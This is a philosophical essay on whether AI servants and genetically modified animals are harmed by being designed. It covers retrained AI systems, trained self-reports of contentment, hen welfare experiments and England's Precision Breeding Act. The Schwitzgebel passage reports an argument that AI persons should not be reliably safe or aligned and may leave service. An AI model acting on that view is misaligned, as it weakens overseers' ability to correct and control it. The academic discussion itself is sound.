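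Unlike hens, AI systems may have an unmodified version to compare them with. Training a modern AI system adjusts a very large set of numbers, and developers can save those numbers at any stage. If a system already had wants and further training made it eager to serve, a copy saved before that training would preserve the earlier version exactly.

| Comparator | Servant built from nothing | Existing system retrained to serve |
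|---|---|---|
| Its own earlier life | None | Yes, if it is still the same being |
| The life it would otherwise have had | None, on the usual view | Yes, if it is still the same being |
| Parent stock | None | The saved version, if the retrained system is a new being |
| Norm of the species | None | None |
| A life worth living | Yes | Yes |

Neither Petersen nor Bales discusses whether a saved version is the same being as the system that developers later make from it, but Bales makes two relevant remarks that seem to conflict. He says in a footnote that AI systems might experience brainwashing if training changed their desires, which implies that a system survives the change. He also says that a non-servile system's psychology would differ so much from a servile one's that it would presumably be a different system. The remarks are compatible if identity depends on a continuous history,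 because a retrained system shares a history with its earlier self, while two systems built separately do not share one. If identity depends on psychological similarity, thorough enough retraining would end one being and create another.

In *Designing People to Serve* (2011), Petersen considers whether a robot might be its body. The same body could be programmed to love sculpting or to love laundry, so programming it to love laundry might harm the robot. But on this view the robot would exist before anyone programmed it, and dismantling the unprogrammed body would harm it too. Petersen finds this absurd. Someone who thinks that a hen is an organism, and so existed before she could feel anything, may find it less absurd.

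A saved version can also run at the same time as the retrained system. The two would then be separate individuals, so the saved version would not be the retrained system's past, though it could show what that past was like. It would be a more exact record than the Alberta chickens, which were descendants of the 1957 birds. But we might learn little from it about needs, because an early version may have had no stable wants or no welfare at all.

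### The laundry lover and the sculptor

Petersen imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic, which can make a person with almost any built-in desires at the press of a button. He starts with people much like us, then considers a person who loves mathematics or sculpture more than most people do. The next person gets her greatest pleasure from making others happy, and the last gets hers from clean, folded laundry. At each step Petersen looks for a difference that would make it wrong to press the new button, and he doesn't find a convincing one.

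Petersen argues that the laundry lover isn't less free just because the machine's owner chose its desires. He imagines that natural selection eventually produces humans with unusually strong desires to pursue art or science. They would surely be as free as we are, and if the machine then built an exact physical copy of one of them, it would be odd to call the copy less free just because of its origin. He also requires that the servant be able to reflect on its desires. If it reasoned its way out of them, forcing it to go on working would be wrong. He also thinks that if people stopped wearing clothes, they would owe it to the laundry lover to dirty some for it to wash.

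Critics can also object that a life of laundry is a poor one, however pleasant. John Stuart Mill thought the higher of two pleasures is the one that people who have experienced both prefer. Petersen points out that the laundry lover might experience Shakespeare and still prefer laundry. And even if the sculptor's life would be better, the laundry lover could not have been the sculptor, so creating it did not make it worse off.

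Suppose, using invented scores, that the laundry lover's life would score +40 and the sculptor's +60. If the owner can press only one button, choosing the laundry lover produces 20 points less welfare. Petersen accepts that this choice may be wrong although it harms nobody. But if the owner can press both, the laundry lover adds a good life and takes nothing from the sculptor. Petersen argues that if it were wrong to add a good life because better ones were possible, humans would have to stop reproducing once the machine could make people capable of higher pleasures than ours.

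Computers and electricity are limited, so a builder usually has to choose which AI systems to build. But a company that sells laundry robots has no commercial reason to build a sculptor. Its realistic alternative may be to build no person at all, which supports Petersen's case.

The claim that the sculptor's life is better is also debatable. A laundry lover could have more pleasure and fewer frustrated wants than a sculptor who hates half of what she makes. Hedonists might then rank the laundry lover's life higher. Desire theorists might too, if they could compare satisfaction across such different wants. Objective list theorists might rank it lower because it contains less art or less independence.

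### Bad advice and a pill

Chomanski finds Petersen's argument that servants are not harmed by their creation "quite convincing". His own objection, first made in 2019, is that their designers show the vice of manipulativeness because they are too willing to arrange someone else's choices. This objection concerns the designers' attitude, so it could be sound even if the servant were no worse off.

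In his 2023 article, Chomanski argues that the law should not, in general, ban the creation of such servants, except possibly extremely servile ones. He compares a professor who turns a student into his intellectual heir by giving her misleading career advice with one who does so by slipping a mind-control pill into her water. Chomanski thinks the pill is worse because it overrides abilities and values that she had developed independently of the professor. Programmers who build a servant can't do this, because it has no abilities or values to override before they program it.

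That reply works for a servant built from scratch. But if developers took a system that already had its own values and retrained it to love serving, that would be much closer to giving it the pill.

Chomanski also considers the complaint that servile desires keep a system from reaching its potential. He compares the system to a talented student whose professor steers him towards mediocre graduate programmes, where the student is happy but achieves less than he could have. Chomanski argues that even the professor's conduct would not justify a criminal penalty. However, the analogy is flawed as an account of harm, because the student could have gone to a better programme, but a newly built servant could not have been a system with different ambitions.

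### Bales on autonomy

To set aside the easier objections to servitude, Bales imagines servants who enjoy their work, never have to do anything immoral, and could leave at any time. They want nothing unrelated to serving, and they had these desires from the start. He argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy, meaning their ability to govern themselves.

One reason is that all the servant's desires derive from someone else's. It wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean floor, and to cook because a human wants to eat. Bales compares it to a wife described by the philosopher Thomas Hill, who is so devoted to serving her husband that she wears the clothes he prefers and invites the guests he wants. But even she has some wishes of her own, while the servant has none. The other reason is that the servant's makers gave it its desires so that it would be useful to them, which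 Bales thinks shows disrespect for its ability to act for its own reasons.

Bales accepts that the servant is probably no worse off for having been created as one, since otherwise there would have been no system or a different one. But he holds that an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off. If a husband changes his wife's restaurant order while she is away from the table, because he thinks she should eat something healthier, he may wrong her even if she ends up no worse off.

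The restaurant example shows that a harmless act can be wrong, but it doesn't show that creating somebody can wrong them, because the husband overrides a choice his wife had already made. Bales takes a closer case from Gregory Kavka, in which a couple have a child solely to sell it into slavery. The child might prefer this life to never existing, but the couple still act wrongly. Bales explains this with an idea from Doran Smolkin, that creating someone can wrong them if their life will lack central goods needed for flourishing. Autonomy is one of these goods, so creating the servant wrongs it in the same way, though it is no worse off.

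This example is more persuasive than the restaurant one, but an enslaved child would probably face coercion and have many frustrated wants. Bales has excluded both from the servant's life, so some of our horror at the couple's plan may come from features that the servant's case doesn't share.

### Does the autonomy argument need an undesigned counterpart?

"Impairing" autonomy usually suggests reducing it, but a newly built AI servant never had more autonomy than it has now. Bales allows for this by saying that impairing autonomy could mean failing in a duty to respect it, leaving someone without any, or leaving them with less than they would have in some relevant alternative. Only the third meaning requires a comparison with another life.

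His main reasons don't require one either. We can find out whether a servant's desires derive from its owner's by asking what happens when the owner's desires change. Schwitzgebel and Garza do this with Robo-Jeeves, a robot butler that adopts every wish of its owner, Wooster. If Wooster irrationally prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, Robo-Jeeves must have the same circular preferences. We can establish this by considering one robot in different circumstances, without describing a robot that nobody designed to serve.

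Bales also draws on Alfred Mele's view that makers compel a being's desires if they give it desires that it can't in practice shed. We could test that too by seeing how the same system responds to reasons for change, without comparing it to an undesigned system. This helps the argument, because an undesigned AI system is hard to imagine. The realistic alternative to a system designed to serve is one designed for something else.

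Petersen's exact copy is a harder problem for Bales, because if two people are physically identical, it seems they must be equally able to govern themselves. Bales assumes that autonomy depends partly on history and on relationships with others. He supports this with Mele's case of a dean who hypnotises a student, Beth, until she is as industrious as another student, Ann. The two are then much alike, but only Beth seems to have lost autonomy. The case is persuasive partly because Beth had other values before the hypnosis, whereas a servant built from nothing had no earlier values. It therefore supports Bales's conclusion more strongly for retrained systems than for new ones, although he limits his argument to new ones.

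The argument also doesn't show that the servant has low welfare. Bales regards autonomy as central to a life well lived, so on an objective list theory the servant's life lacks something important. A hedonist could agree that the servant has no autonomy and still think its life is going very well.

The argument also doesn't apply easily to animals. Petersen argues that breeders didn't wrong Labradors by giving them a desire to fetch. Bales replies that a Labrador has plenty of other desires, and often wants to fetch more than its owner wants it to. He adds that respecting a dog's agency probably requires something different from respecting a person's. Like the Labrador, a hen that doesn't want a nest still has wants that aren't copies of her owner's.

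### Self-respect without a better life

Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss a cow from a Douglas Adams novel that walks up to diners, recommends parts of its body and looks forward to being eaten. They decline to argue that its makers should have designed a cow that enjoyed a long life in a meadow, partly because they don't think parents have to create the child with the greatest possible balance of pleasure over pain, and partly because the cow might exist in a world with no meadow available.

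They object that the cow lacks self-respect. It is as intelligent as the diners and matters as much as they do, but it treats its life as less important than their meal. They therefore propose that any AI system deserving humanlike moral consideration should have "an appropriate appreciation of its own value and moral status". We can check whether a system meets this standard by comparing its opinion of itself with its actual status, so we don't need to identify a better life it might have had.

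Schwitzgebel and Garza find Sun Probe a harder case, because a scientific mission might be worth dying for. They compare it with Second Probe, which grows up among other robots, explores different values and eventually chooses the same dive. By then, the two could be physically and psychologically identical except for their memories. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that only Second Probe has had a fair chance to make its values its own, so they also propose that AI systems able to reflect on their values should have time to explore and perhaps change them. This opposes Petersen's claim about exact copies. If the dives feel the same, any complaint on Sun Probe's behalf must rest on something other than how much it enjoys its last moments.

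*Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (Schwitzgebel 2025) applies the demand for self-respect to a gentler case. Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, is an Artificial Friend designed to be devoted to a girl, Josie. At the end of the novel she stands in a junkyard, contentedly remembering her years of service. Schwitzgebel admits that nobody is unhappy because Klara exists and that several people are happier, but he still calls her creation an atrocity because she can't value herself as Josie's equal.

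Schwitzgebel defends the importance of self-respect by asking us to imagine a being that doesn't recognise its own worth, and then to add that recognition while changing as little else as possible. He expects us to agree that the world has improved, even before we consider the consequences. This resembles a comparison with an unmodified counterpart, but his claim is about which world is better, so it doesn't matter whether Klara with self-respect would still be Klara. For the same reason, the test can't show that self-respect would make her better off, and Schwitzgebel claims only that it is good in itself.

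Another of his arguments starts from the respect we owe other people. Suppose you see a train full of passengers in a mirror and then realise that one of them is you. It would be strange to decide that this passenger alone deserved no respect. This is a good argument against the cow's view of its own life, but it is less clearly an objection to Klara's devotion, because she might believe that she matters as much as Josie and still care more about Josie.

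Schwitzgebel finds some kinds of service acceptable. He describes Cam, a man who has cleaned up a university cafeteria since the 1980s and spends his free time reading and riding his motorcycle. A self-respecting robot could choose such a life, but it would leave if conditions became bad, and it wouldn't give up its motorcycle just because a human wanted it. Schwitzgebel concludes that AI systems with humanlike moral status should not be reliably safe for humans or always share human goals, though he allows exceptions in extreme cases, such as a risk to all of humanity.

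He also answers the objection that a happy servant would otherwise not exist. He imagines a couple who have a child only on the understanding that they will give it a happy life and painlessly kill it at age nine. The child might prefer this to never existing, but the parents act wrongly. However, their plan includes killing a child who could have gone on living, so it harms the child in the ordinary comparative sense. The example is therefore a good objection to switching Klara off at her owner's convenience, but it offers less support for the claim that creating her wronged her.

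### When the system says it is content

Klara would say she was happy, and readers can believe her because they can read her thoughts. People would have to judge a real system mainly by its behaviour and words, and training can shape both. Robo-Jeeves agrees with its owner's political views, whatever they are, so if its owner hoped to hear that it enjoyed its work, its saying so would be weak evidence of enjoyment.

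Suppose we think a system is equally likely to be content or discontented. Without any training in how to talk about itself, it might say it was content 90% of the time if it was and 30% of the time if it wasn't. Hearing it say so would raise the probability that it was content from 50% to 75%. Now suppose its developer has rewarded cheerful answers, so that the figures are 99% and 97%. The same words would raise the probability only to about 50.5%. (All these figures are invented.)

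A complaint would be more informative. The system trained to be cheerful would complain 1% of the time if it was content and 3% of the time if it wasn't, so a complaint would lower the probability that it was content from 50% to 25%.

Training might also have made the system truly content, in which case its report would be accurate. But the report would not settle the disagreement with Bales or Schwitzgebel, who already assume that the servant is happy. Telling the system how its makers shaped it might not change its answer either. Sun Probe, for example, knows that its desires came from its makers and joyfully approves.

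Comparing the system with a version saved before it was trained to be cheerful offers a partial check. If the earlier version called a task unpleasant and the retrained one calls it delightful, the training changed something, but the answers alone don't show whether it changed the system's feelings or only its words. The earlier version's answers may not reflect its feelings either. If it learned to speak from human writing, it may describe drudgery as people do, regardless of what it feels or whether it feels anything. Schwitzgebel doesn't expect anyone to learn how to distinguish real consciousness from mimicry within the next twenty years.

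Developers could also ask the earlier version whether it would agree to the retraining. A refusal might be a reason not to go ahead, especially if the retrained system would be the same being. But it would express what the earlier version wanted and would not show that the later system fared badly, just as a free-range hen's wants can't show how well a caged hen is doing.

Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend avoiding the situation by not creating an AI system if it is unclear whether it would deserve humanlike moral consideration. They acknowledge that this policy could be quite restrictive.

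## What counts as evidence when the being has never lived any other way?

A developer can train an AI system to call itself content, so its words may reveal little about how it feels. But even if a hen from a blind line could talk, and nobody had influenced her answers, she could describe her own life but not compare it with a sighted one, because she has never seen anything. A farmer who pities her can't make the comparison either, because he knows what sight is like but has never experienced blindness or life as a hen.

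The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes the same mutual ignorance between people who have always been sighted and people who have always been blind. Neither group can appreciate what the other's experience is like. Wearing a blindfold for an afternoon doesn't help much, because it teaches a sighted person what it is like to lose sight suddenly. That is closer to the situation of a hen blinded as an adult than to that of a hen that hatched blind.

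### Values that nobody can know in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that we can't know the value of some experiences until we have had them. Her main example is having a first child. In standard decision theory, a person choosing whether to become a parent should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

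expected value = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + …

Paul objects that the would-be parent can't know the values of the outcomes. She compares the parent to Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who knows all the physical facts about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Until Mary sees red, she doesn't know what seeing it is like, so she can't know whether she will find it joyful or frightening. Decision rules designed for ignorance don't help the parent. For example, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad requires no probabilities, but it still requires knowing how good or bad each outcome would be.

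Paul holds that if someone who can't conceive is deeply sad because she thinks parenthood would have felt wonderful, her sadness is not rational, though it isn't wrong or blameworthy either. By the same reasoning, a man born blind could not rationally regret missing colour, or be glad to miss it, based on how he imagines it. Paul's argument is only about what we can know, so it leaves open whether he has missed anything.

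*Expecting the Unexpected* argues that similar experiences give us partial knowledge of a new one, which is often enough to estimate its value. For example, looking after a much younger sibling tells a person something about parenthood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this argument is weakest for gaining or losing a sense, because there may be no similar experience to draw on.

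We could instead rely on statistics about how others fare. Paul finds this a bizarre way to decide whether to have a child, because it requires people to ignore their own feelings about their lives. That objection doesn't apply to a breeder choosing which hens to produce, since the hens aren't making the choice. But the statistics have to come from the right group. The philosopher Sarah Moss imagines that half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one can't rely on the first figure. Similarly, figures about ordinary hens may not apply to a modified hen, because the modification may have made her an exception.

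Paul mentions one fanciful way around the problem. If a perfect physical duplicate of you had a child and then told you what value to assign to the experience, you could use that value when deciding whether to have a child yourself. You would know how good the experience was without knowing what it was like. The closest thing a modified hen has to a duplicate is an unmodified sister, but the sister differs in the trait whose value we want to know.

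### People who have lived only one way

People with impairments can tell us how their lives are going, and outsiders often guess badly. Gerhart and colleagues (1994), in *Quality of Life Following Spinal Cord Injury*, asked emergency staff to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18% thought they would be glad to be alive, whereas 92% of a comparison group with such injuries were. Only 17% of the staff expected an average or better quality of life, but 86% of the injured people reported one. The staff saw patients on what was probably the worst day of their lives and seldom saw how they were living years later.

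Serious impairment does lower some people's happiness ratings. In *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), Brickman and colleagues interviewed 29 people paralysed in accidents and 22 people who had not had such an accident. On a scale from 0 to 5, the paralysed group rated their present happiness at an average of 2.96, and the others rated theirs at 3.82. But the paralysed group also rated their past happiness much higher, at 4.41 compared with 3.32. They had probably not been unusually happy before their accidents, so they likely remembered their old lives too fondly. Even someone who has lived both ways may therefore be a poor judge of the difference.

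A modification made before birth is more like an impairment someone is born with than one acquired later. *The Role of Disability Self-Concept in Adaptation to Congenital or Acquired Disability* (Bogart, 2014) reports an online survey of 226 people with mobility disabilities. Those born with their disability were more satisfied with life than those who had acquired one. A stronger sense of identity as a disabled person and more confidence in managing the disability seemed to explain part of the difference. The survey compared different people at one time, and their conditions may have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests that we will overestimate the harm of a modification made before birth if we judge it by how people feel after losing an ability.

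The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes gives the best-known case for believing such testimony in *The Minority Body* (2016). She holds that a physical disability makes a person different but doesn't by itself make them worse off, though it can be bad in some respects and an unjust society can make it much worse. Part of her evidence is that many disabled people say they value their disabilities. The usual reply is that they have adapted their preferences to what they can have. Barnes objects that this reply is circular, because we suspect adaptation only if we already think the condition is bad. For example, we don't dismiss a man's contentment by saying he has adapted to being unable to bear children.

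Barnes is right that adaptation alone doesn't discredit a report, but critics can make a more precise objection. A person who gives a high rating may really feel better, in which case a hedonist should accept it. Or the person may feel much as before but have a lower standard for "good", which makes the rating misleading. Researchers can partly separate these cases by asking about mood throughout the day rather than about life as a whole. Riis and colleagues did this for a week with 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005). The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy group's, although healthy people expected dialysis to make them much less happy.

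Testimony can also understate how well people are doing, because they may lack a good way to describe their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Barnes's point that society offers disabled people the role of "brave inspiration" more readily than that of someone thriving in an unusual body.

The testimony of a contented person born blind doesn't show whether sight would have made them more or less content. Testimony is good evidence about the life a person has, but much weaker evidence about a life they might have had. The same limit applies to sighted people who are sure their own lives are better.

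### People born unable to feel pain

Pain is a useful case because Shriver proposed making livestock mind it less. In *An SCN9A Channelopathy Causes Congenital Inability to Experience Pain* (2006), Cox and colleagues described six children from three families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain anywhere in their bodies. All had bitten and injured their lips or tongues when they were small, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had also had broken bones or bone infections, which others noticed only later, for example because a child limped.

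The researchers had learned of the condition, an inability to feel pain, through a boy who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals as a street performer. He died at about fourteen, after jumping off a roof. The older children with the condition had learned which events ought to hurt, and acted as if they were in pain after a football tackle. An observer who relied on this behaviour would have wrongly concluded that they felt pain.

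Habib and colleagues (2019) described a milder case, a 66-year-old woman with a rare genetic change who had felt little pain all her life and was unusually free of anxiety. She often noticed a burn only when she smelled it. Doctors found severe degeneration in her hip, though it had not hurt. She said she had suffered very little, and there is no reason to doubt her.

We should be careful about generalising from either case. Doctors are more likely to discover the condition in people who injure themselves or need surgery, so they may miss those whom it hardly affects. Adult testimony also leaves out people who died in childhood, who include some of those who fared worst. People with the condition also had families and doctors to look for injuries, whereas a pig that felt no pain would depend on a farmer with hundreds of other pigs to check.

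### How to ask an animal

Animals can't rate their lives, but researchers can use a choice test, offering an animal two or more options and recording which it takes. A hen may prefer peat to sawdust, but this doesn't show how much she cares about either, and she may be choosing the less bad of two poor options.

Researchers measure how much an animal wants something by how hard it will work to get it. The idea comes from economics. People who keep buying a product as its price rises probably regard it as a necessity rather than a luxury. For hens, the measure is often how much force they will use to push open a door. De Jong, Wolthuis-Fillerup and van Reenen (2007), in *Strength of preference for dustbathing and foraging substrates in laying hens*, put peat, sand, wood shavings or bare wire behind a weighted door. Almost all the hens that dustbathed had worked for peat, and only some had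 worked for sand or shavings.

A test of how much an animal wants something has to use a task that suits the animal. Wichman (2007), in *Influence of Rearing Environment on Development of Perching and Dustbathing Behaviour*, explains that rats may struggle to learn that food of a certain colour is poisonous, though they can learn this about a flavour. A push-door suits hens because it resembles pushing through undergrowth towards something they can see. It might not suit a hen that is blind or has weak legs, so a bird modified in either way may push less even if it wants the reward just as much.

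How hard an animal works also doesn't show whether it is seeking pleasure or relief. *Working for a dustbath* tested hens both when they had recently dustbathed and when they had been deprived of dustbathing. Of the ten hens that opened the door for peat, six pushed more weight when deprived, three pushed more when not deprived, and one pushed the same in both conditions. The averages were 860 g when deprived and 682.5 g when not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A hen without peat probably suffers if hens work for relief, but if they work mainly for pleasure, she misses something good and may not suffer.

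Stress hormones, mainly corticosterone in chickens, provide evidence that doesn't depend on what an animal chooses to do. *The influence of losing or gaining access to peat* (Wichman and Keeling, 2009) cites research in which hens accustomed to litter had a stronger stress response when they lost it. But exercise and mating can also raise stress hormones, so a high reading shows that an animal is aroused, but not necessarily that it feels bad.

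Some researchers try to measure mood by testing how an animal interprets an ambiguous signal. In *Cognitive Bias and Affective State* (2004), Emma Harding and colleagues trained rats to press a lever for food when they heard one tone, and to leave it alone when they heard another to avoid an unpleasant noise. They then played tones in between. Rats living in unpredictable conditions were slower to press the lever, and less likely to, when a tone resembled the one for food. This looks like pessimism, and anxious or depressed people show a similar tendency. The test compares moods fairly only if both groups hear the tones equally well, learn the task equally well and want the food equally. A modified animal could differ in any of these ways.

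### Hens that had never had peat

Hens clean their feathers by dustbathing, working dry, dusty material through them and shaking it out. Hens kept without such material still go through the motions on a bare floor, which researchers call sham dustbathing. A hen who has only ever done this might regard it as normal and miss nothing. Wichman and Linda Keeling tested this experimentally in *Hens are motivated to dustbathe in peat* (2008).

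In one experiment, 48 newly hatched chicks lived in pens of four. Each pen had a wooden box, which contained peat in half the pens and a sheet of corrugated paper in the others. At about six weeks, half of the birds from each group moved to pens with the other material. The four resulting groups had peat always, never, only early in life, or only later.

When the birds were 27 weeks old, the researchers tested 28 of them with a push-door. They first trained the hens to go through it for food. All the birds then went without peat for five days before testing began. Every fifth day, each hen had 20 minutes to push through the door to a box of peat, and 40 minutes to start dustbathing. The researchers made the door one newton harder to open each time, until the hen failed.

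On average, the hens opened the door against a resistance of up to 13.9 newtons, about the weight of 1.4 kg. According to Wichman, hens in another study had pushed about as hard for food after 24 hours without any. Earlier experience of peat, whether early in life (*p* = 0.31) or later (*p* = 0.57), made no statistically significant difference to how hard the hens in the first study pushed.

*Hens are motivated to dustbathe in peat* concludes that sham dustbathing does not satisfy even hens that have never known anything else. This is probably right, but the push-door result supports it less directly than it seems to. Hens with recent experience of peat dustbathed on their first visit. Of the hens that had never had peat, only one dustbathed on its first visit, but most of the rest started on their second, so most had already dustbathed in peat by the time the door was hard to open. Their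 first visits aren't evidence that they wanted peat either, because they had found food behind the same door in training.

The experiment shows that a hen raised without peat can come to want it after about an hour near it, but not that she wanted it before she found it. Wichman acknowledges that this is almost impossible to test, because researchers have to show an animal a resource before the animal can work for it. The experiment also had only about seven hens in each group, so it could have missed a moderate difference in how hard the groups pushed.

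The evidence is better for the time before a hen finds what she lacks. Wichman and Keeling filmed the same birds at about six and sixteen weeks. Birds on paper had more very short and very long dustbaths than birds on peat, as if they kept giving up or starting again. They also did less of the side-rubbing that works dust into the feathers. Wichman and Keeling think this could be a sign of frustration, but dustbathing without dust might look like this whatever the hen feels. Research on nests is more persuasive. According to Wichman, hens without a nest behaved the same way before laying whether or not they had ever had one, so a hen can apparently search for something she has never known.

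The birds that lost peat at six weeks seemed to do worse than those that had never had it. They waited about a day longer before their first dustbath than birds that had just gained peat. At sixteen weeks, they still interrupted their dustbaths to lie motionless more than the other groups did. Losing something may be harder than never having had it, as with human impairments.

An inexperienced animal may also ignore something it would come to want. In *The role of perception in the causation of dustbathing behaviour*, Petherick, Seawright and colleagues (1995) compared birds reared with peat and birds reared on wire. According to Wichman, chicks new to peat readily dustbathed when it was under their wire floor, but not when it was in a box placed in their cage for an hour. They seemed to be afraid of the box. *Why do hens sham dustbathe when they have litter* suggests that hens prevented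 from dustbathing when young may keep using the bare floor even when litter is available. So if a breeder offers a modified hen a nest for one morning and she ignores it, that is only weak evidence that she would not come to want one.

None of these hens had been genetically modified, though. They had lived without peat but had inherited whatever makes hens want it. The results are therefore evidence about modified animals that keep the relevant want and lack the thing wanted, not about animals that no longer have the want. To find out which kind a modified hen is, researchers would have to let her use a nest several times and then measure how hard she works for it. If she works as hard as an ordinary hen, the modification has not removed the want. If she doesn't, she may no longer want a nest, but a push-door test can't show whether she has lost something good, because that depends on which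 theory of welfare is correct.

### Unmodified siblings

The best available substitute for a missing counterpart is usually an unmodified sibling living in the same conditions. For a hen from a blind line, though, the sibling still shows only how another bird fares. Breeders can often produce both kinds from the same parents. If one parent has a single copy of a modified gene and the other has none, about half their chicks will inherit it. The two kinds then have much the same ancestry and can hatch on the same day in the same incubator. Thompson recommends comparing modified animals with unmodified controls on standard veterinary measures and on behaviour.

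For the first animals of an edited line, the choice of sibling for comparison matters a great deal, because laboratory procedures can affect animals even if nobody changes a gene. The National Research Council's *Animal Biotechnology* (2002) reports that 31.7% of calves from embryos cultured in a laboratory weighed more than 50 kg at birth, compared with at most 10% of calves produced by artificial insemination or ordinary embryo transfer. Around the time of birth, 14.4% of the laboratory calves died, compared with 6.1% of calves from artificial insemination.

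Embryo culture caused about 8 extra deaths per 100 calves, and researchers might blame the edit for them if they compared edited calves with siblings from artificial insemination. To isolate the effect of the edit, the control calves should come from embryos that went through the same culture and transfer. But the siblings from artificial insemination are the right comparison for finding out whether the company's whole method makes calves worse off, because that method includes the culture.

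One modified animal may also be a poor guide to another. The older technique of injecting genes into embryos inserts DNA in unpredictable places, where it can disrupt other genes. The National Research Council cites an estimate that this happened in 5% to 10% of modified mouse lines. Some of the damage appears only when an animal inherits two copies of the inserted DNA. Mice with one copy of a certain viral gene seemed normal, but their offspring with two had shortened hind limbs and brain defects, which a study of only the first generation would have missed.

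Other problems appear only with age or under strain. Several of the Beltsville pigs, which carried a human growth-hormone gene, died while confined in a restraint device or just afterward. Some modified mice developed weak bones only at about two months old. The National Research Council therefore recommends using several measures of welfare to monitor modified animals throughout their lives, and sometimes their descendants too.

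A deeper problem is that a modification can change the measure of an animal's welfare as well as the welfare itself. In an invented example, an animal's stress reading equals its distress multiplied by the strength of its body's response. An ordinary hen with a distress of 10 and a response of 2 has a reading of 20. Her modified sister is just as distressed, but her response is only 1, so her reading is 10. An observer comparing the readings would wrongly conclude that the modification had halved her distress.

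Researchers can test the adrenal glands by injecting both hens with ACTH, the hormone that makes these glands release corticosterone. If the modified hen releases half as much as the other hen from the same dose, her glands are less responsive, and her low reading does not prove that she is calm. If she releases the same amount, her glands do not explain the low reading, but the modification may still have weakened the link between her feelings and her brain's signal to the glands.

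The best response is to use measures that the modification is unlikely to have changed. For the hypothetical hens that no longer mind lacking a nest, a mood test unrelated to nests would be better than timing their search for one. For animals altered to feel less pain, limping and loss of appetite are unreliable signs, so researchers should examine the joints. Thompson observes that animal scientists from different specialities already treat one another's main results as nuisances to control for. With modified animals, they need one another's measures, because each measure may fail for a different reason.

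### What each kind of evidence can establish

The following list ranks evidence for comparing a modified animal's welfare with an unmodified sibling's, starting with the evidence that the modification is least likely to distort.

| Rank | Evidence | What it can establish | How a modification can mislead us |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Injury, disease and early death | Whether the animal's body is in worse condition | Damage may no longer hurt |
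| 2 | Work for a resource, after several chances to use it | Whether the animal wants it, and roughly how much | The animal may be less able to do the task |
| 3 | Tests of mood | Which group seems to feel better overall | It may change learning, senses or appetite |
| 4 | Stress hormones | Whether the body is reacting | It may weaken the reaction but not the feeling |
| 5 | A single choice by an inexperienced animal | What attracts it at first | Fear or habit can hide a want, as in any animal |
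| 6 | No sign of missing anything | Very little | It may have removed the sign |
| 7 | An observer's idea of how it would feel | Almost nothing | The observer imagines losing the ability |

The order of the rows would change with the theory of welfare. A strict hedonist who trusted the mood tests would put them first, since a painless broken bone matters to a hedonist only for its effects on feelings. A desire theorist would put first how hard the being will work for a resource. Nobody has a good reason to move the bottom two rows up.

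People's testimony is the best evidence of how their own lives feel, provided that they can speak freely. It is weaker evidence of whether they would have been better off otherwise than comparisons with siblings who don't have the condition. Those comparisons are also limited, because how well people with an impairment fare depends partly on how others treat them. If a deaf woman is less satisfied than her hearing sister, the cause may be her deafness, or it may be that nobody in her family learned to sign.

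## How do laws and regulators compare modified animals with unmodified ones?

Shriver wanted the rule that a modified animal must be no worse off to become law. England's *Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023* goes some way towards this, although it does not specify what the animal should be compared with. The Act covers "precision bred" plants and animals, meaning those modified with modern biotechnology to have features that traditional breeding could also have produced. Cattle edited to carry a natural gene for hornlessness could qualify, but a pig with a gene from an unrelated species would stay under the rules for genetically modified organisms.

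### What the developer declares and who checks it

Before marketing a precision-bred vertebrate in England, a developer must declare that it does not expect the health or welfare of the animal, or of its qualifying progeny, to be "adversely affected" by any precision-bred trait. The developer must also assess the risks that could reasonably be expected from each trait and explain how it looked for them.

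A welfare advisory body then reports to the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, on whether the developer took reasonable steps to identify the relevant traits and risks, assessed the risks appropriately, and took account of the traits and risks it identified. The minister may authorise the animal only if satisfied on these points.

The advisory body and the minister check the developer's assessment, but neither has to find that the animals will fare well. A developer who did careful work and reached the wrong answer could therefore still get an authorisation. Once the animals are on sale, regulations may require developers and others to report on the animals' health and welfare, and may allow the minister to revoke an authorisation if the traits seem likely to harm the animals. At that stage the minister has to judge the animals rather than the developer's assessment.

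### The comparison the Act implies

The claim that a trait adversely affects an animal is causal. The natural way to test it is to compare animals that have the trait with similar animals that lack it, such as unedited siblings.

The wording gives little support to a defence that a company might raise, that the trait made none of the animals in later generations worse off because none could have existed without it. The wording concerns the trait's effect on the animal, whereas the non-identity problem concerns the effect of the decision to breed the animal. If a trait inflames a pig's joints, it harms that pig's welfare, regardless of which other pig might have been born.

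The Act does not specify which line the similar animals used for comparison should come from. Because it covers only the effects of the new trait, the line that the developer edited seems to fit best. An edited broiler that was no lamer than its unedited sister would then pass, even if both were lame, because ordinary breeding had caused the lameness. The standard can therefore fall between edits if ordinary breeding worsens welfare, as it can under Rollin's rule.

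The Act also doesn't specify the animals' surroundings. "Slick" cattle have a natural mutation that gives them a short, sleek coat and helps them lose heat, and researchers have edited Angus cattle to have a similar coat. Dolezel, Eckerstorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Perspectives on Genetically Modified Animals for Agriculture and Aquaculture*, point out that nobody yet understands how the edited cattle respond to cold. A developer who truthfully expects no harm to these cattle on a hot ranch might therefore be wrong about how they would fare on a colder hillside in Cumbria.

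The Act seems stricter than Shriver's version in one respect. His version would allow the hypothetical broilers that grew faster but resisted disease, because the two edits together reduced their average suffering. Under the Act, the test is whether *any* precision-bred trait has an adverse effect, and the fast growth would have one, whatever the other edit did. The developer could avoid this only by persuading the minister to treat the two changes as a single trait.

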